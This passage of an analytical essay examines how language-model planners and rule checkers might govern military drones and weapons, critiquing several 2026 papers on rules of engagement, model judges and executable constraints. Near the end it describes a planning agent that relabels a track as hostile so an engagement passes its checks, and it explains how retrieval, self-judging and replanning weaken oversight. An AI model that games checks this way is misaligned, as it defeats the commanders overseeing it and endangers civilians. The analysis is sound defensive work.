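Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, leave the rules in English. In their design, a language model directs drones, ground vehicles and robots that guard a checkpoint with four gates. An order goes through six steps:

1. A person or a sensor sends a command in ordinary language.
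2. A retrieval program scores 30 stored rules by their similarity to the command and picks the top three.
3. The software combines the command, the three rules and the current state of each device into a prompt.
4. The model replies with a list of devices and commands in a fixed format.
5. The same model, with a different prompt, judges whether the plan complies with the rules.
6. The software sends approved commands to the devices, and the judge uses their new positions to check that the action took place.

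The rules consist of ten ROE, ten workflow rules and ten limits on what each device may do. For example, drones may only observe, and every gate must keep at least one device. ROE-05 stops operators from overriding the other rules. ROE-10 requires defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous, so it provides a default for missing information, which many rule sets do not have. None of the ten ROE mentions self-defence, which no other restriction may limit under the US standing rules.

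Solanki and colleagues gave ten fixed commands to four small open models in a simulated checkpoint. They scored "strict" success by exact compliance and "hybrid" success by the judge's final verdict. The table gives the hybrid scores in percent.

| Type of command | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline control | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Unknown vehicle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
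| Recovery | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Several events at once | 100 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| Policy violation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Gemma-2B also scored 100 percent on the strict measure, while LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 70 percent, down from 80 percent overall. Average time from command to completion ranged from 4.17 seconds for Gemma-2B to 6.79 seconds for Qwen-2.5-7B. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, was both the fastest and the most successful, which does not fit the trade-off between reasoning capacity and speed that Solanki and colleagues describe.

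These results are thin evidence about ROE. The percentages are consistent with a single run of each command, with only one command in the policy row. At 95 percent confidence, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent, by the same formula as for the three *Ford* firings. None of the commands is an order to use force. The command written to provoke a violation sends every device to the east gate, which would leave the other gates empty. For the hybrid scores, each model also judged its own plans, so Qwen's zeros could reflect bad plans, harsh scoring or both.

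Retrieval can leave out the rule that matters most. In Solanki and colleagues' example of an unknown vehicle, the program picks an inspection procedure, a rule on checking identity and a rule on restricted zones, but not the rule on lethal force. It scores each rule partly by dividing the number of words the rule shares with the command by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A hypothetical command, "clear the west gate", might well lead to violence, but it shares no words with the rule on lethal force, so that rule would score zero on this part. The other part of the score compares spelling, not meaning. There are only 30 rules, so a designer could put all of them in every prompt. If the judge receives only the same three rules as the planner, it can't detect a breach of the other 27.

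A judge that runs on the same model as the planner may make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of plans break a rule and the judge catches 90 percent of those. If its errors are independent of the planner's, 0.5 percent of all plans break a rule and get through. If half of the rule-breaking plans come from a misreading that the judge repeats, and it still catches 90 percent of the rest, the figure rises to 2.75 percent.

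*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that model judges are unreliable in other ways. Rewording the marking instructions can change a judge's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. In one experiment, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false positive rate by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to exploration and sorting than to certification.

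### The words in ROE-01

ROE-01 forbids "lethal or violent force" unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. The language model can parse the rule, but someone still has to decide what evidence counts as confirmation. The proxies below are invented.

| Words in the rule | Possible proxy | Case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal or violent force | A list of weapon commands | A ground vehicle that blocks a speeding car may kill the driver |
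| Hostile intent | The car crosses a line 50 metres from the gate at over 10 metres a second, after two warnings | The brakes have failed, or the driver doesn't understand the warnings |
| Confirmed | Two sensors agree, each at least 95 percent certain | Two cameras make the same mistake in the same glare |
| Sensor evidence | Readings less than two seconds old from listed sensors | A guard sees a rifle that no camera shows |

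If nobody writes measurable proxies for the words in a rule, the model interprets each word itself, perhaps differently each time. An engineer can't directly test how the model interprets "confirmed" the way they can test a 50-metre limit.

The proxies also interact with the other rules. Only ground robots may give spoken warnings, so a driver can't ignore two warnings if no ground robot is within earshot of the gate. At 10 metres a second, a car that crosses the line reaches the gate in five seconds, and the fastest model needed over four seconds on average to complete a mission. Moving the line out to 100 metres would double the time, but more ordinary drivers would cross it before slowing down.

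A programmer can misread the "unless" in ROE-01 in the same way as Sanders's "Shoot if". When the sensors confirm hostile intent, the rule no longer forbids force, but it doesn't order or even authorise it. ROE-03 still requires an attempt at de-escalation first.

### Rules with exceptions

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses a language for a care robot in which each rule gives a default action, followed by "unless" and a list of exceptions, each with its own action. If several exceptions are true, the last one applies. One of the nine rules covers a patient who has stopped exercising. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages the patient instead, and if it has already done that, it asks on a screen what the patient wants. If the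 exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and calls a nurse.

This settles in advance a question that the public accounts of Aegis leave open, which is what happens when two statements apply to one track. The order of the exceptions then becomes a setting in its own right. An invented naval version might read:

> If an unidentified aircraft enters the zone, warn it,
> unless it has ignored a warning, in which case prepare an engagement,
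> unless it is attacking, in which case engage it.

An aircraft that ignores a warning and then attacks meets both exceptions, and the ship engages it. If somebody swapped the last two lines, the ship would only prepare.

An aircraft that attacks before anyone has warned it is a harder case. If the last true exception wins, the ship engages. If the second exception only qualifies the first, the ship must still warn the aircraft first. De Sanctis and colleagues face a similar problem because they want their robot to check a patient for physical problems only after it has offered encouragement. They leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary program, outside these rules. Self-defence at sea needs the same treatment, so it stands outside all the brackets in the escort formula.

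Unlike Arkin's governor, their enforcement software can also replace the robot's action with the one the rule requires. If a governor blocks an action by mistake, the robot does nothing lethal, but a mistaken replacement can be an action that no planner proposed. Because the enforcer can add actions, S = Q ∩ K no longer holds. On a weapon, a designer could restore most of the protection by allowing only harmless replacements, such as holding fire or calling an officer.

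De Sanctis and colleagues tested the software in simulation and on a real robot. The software kept the robot within the rules and added negligible delay. They also found the rules easy to change. In a weapon, this would make it more important to control who may change them. A rehabilitation centre is a much easier setting than a battle, since nobody there is trying to deceive the robot.

### Executable constraints as evidence

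A commander approving an AI agent can't rely on ordinary test results alone. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the tests justify weaker claims about agents than about conventional systems. An agent may keep memories between missions, choose new sources of information and use tools that weren't connected during testing, so the agent in service can differ from the one that was tested.

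They suggest proving narrower claims. One, which they call "executable constraints", is that the system checks actions with serious consequences against formal or semi-formal rules before it commits to them. Another is that the agent has a clearly limited mission. Executable constraints are one part of an argument for fielding a system and can't replace the other parts.

The check can take several forms. A constraint language can block a forbidden action at the point where the model's output would become a command to other software. A two-stage design has engineers prove properties of a policy before deployment, so that the system only has to compare each action with the policy at run time. A third form, the behavioural contract, promises compliance with at least a stated probability. Probabilities need care when an agent acts often. If each action complies with a 99.9 percent chance, and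 the actions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 actions is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Richard and colleagues warn that a mission goal in ordinary language is too vague for an engineer to prove that a system meets it. They would therefore use formal checks for outer limits, such as "never release a weapon outside this area", rather than for goals such as "defend the convoy with appropriate force". If the checker has fixed rules, a tester can also run every combination of its inputs, and the results remain valid when the planner behind it changes.

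*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes giving such constraints legal standing. A planner would write a mission plan in the usual military format and pair paragraphs with rules that a machine can run. The officer who approves the plan would also be executing a legal instrument, and the record would name that officer. A component called a legal interlock would then allow an action, deny it or refer it to a named person. For some kinds of engagement, it could require separate approval from two officers.

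One example is a fictional mountain rescue drone. Before launch, it receives the rules it needs on a dedicated chip, so it can apply them without a radio link. It may not exceed the limits set in the plan, even if nobody can contact it.

The scheme remains a proposal. Blycha and colleagues write that their claims that it prevents certain failures still need a formal specification and a model of possible attacks. They report that simulations were under way on a supercomputer but give no results. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and they accept that the commander and the legal officer still make the judgements of distinction and proportionality.

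### What a checker can limit

None of these works reports a fielded weapon in which such a checker reviews a learning planner's output before the weapon fires. The governor and the language-model framework ran in simulation, and the trial on a physical robot concerned exercise and diet. Military use of agents has begun with tasks further removed from firing weapons. In June 2026, according to Richard and colleagues, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

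The case for a checker is still strong where the danger comes from the planner. Testers can't try every plan a language model might produce, but they can test a short rule about where a weapon may fire. The rule holds for plans nobody imagined, and an engineer can explain it to the commander who has to approve it. Schieman's worry about machines that learn lawful behaviour from examples applies less if the machine doesn't have to learn the limit.

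The main objection is that a checker relies on labels and measurements from other equipment. If K is correct for the reported facts but the report is wrong, the checker passes an unlawful shot without breaking any rule. Suppose the mission threshold is 90 percent, and a classifier is right nine times in ten when it reports 90 percent certainty. Of 100 targets exactly at the threshold, about ten are misidentified, but the governor treats all 100 as identified.

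A checker can catch an error that a planner or crew makes after the data arrives, but it cannot catch an error in the data unless it has a second source. The *Vincennes*'s computer recorded the aircraft as climbing and transmitting a civil code, but the captain was told it was a descending F-14. A checker that read the computer's track data and protected civil aircraft could have blocked those missiles. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot's data labelled that aircraft an anti-radiation missile.

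Planning agents add difficulties that a Patriot battery doesn't have. An agent with permission to update track labels could change "unknown" to "hostile" and then propose an engagement. Each step might pass its own check, even though the engagement is permissible only because the agent changed the label. Designers can prevent this by having the checker use labels that the agent can't edit.

Replanning is the other difficulty. Arkin's governor reports a blocked action so that the planner can try something else, which is useful if the new plan is better. But if the checker wrongly passes 1 percent of unlawful proposals, with independent errors, and the planner tries 20 different unlawful proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Allowing only one retry before the case goes to an officer would reduce that to about 2 percent.
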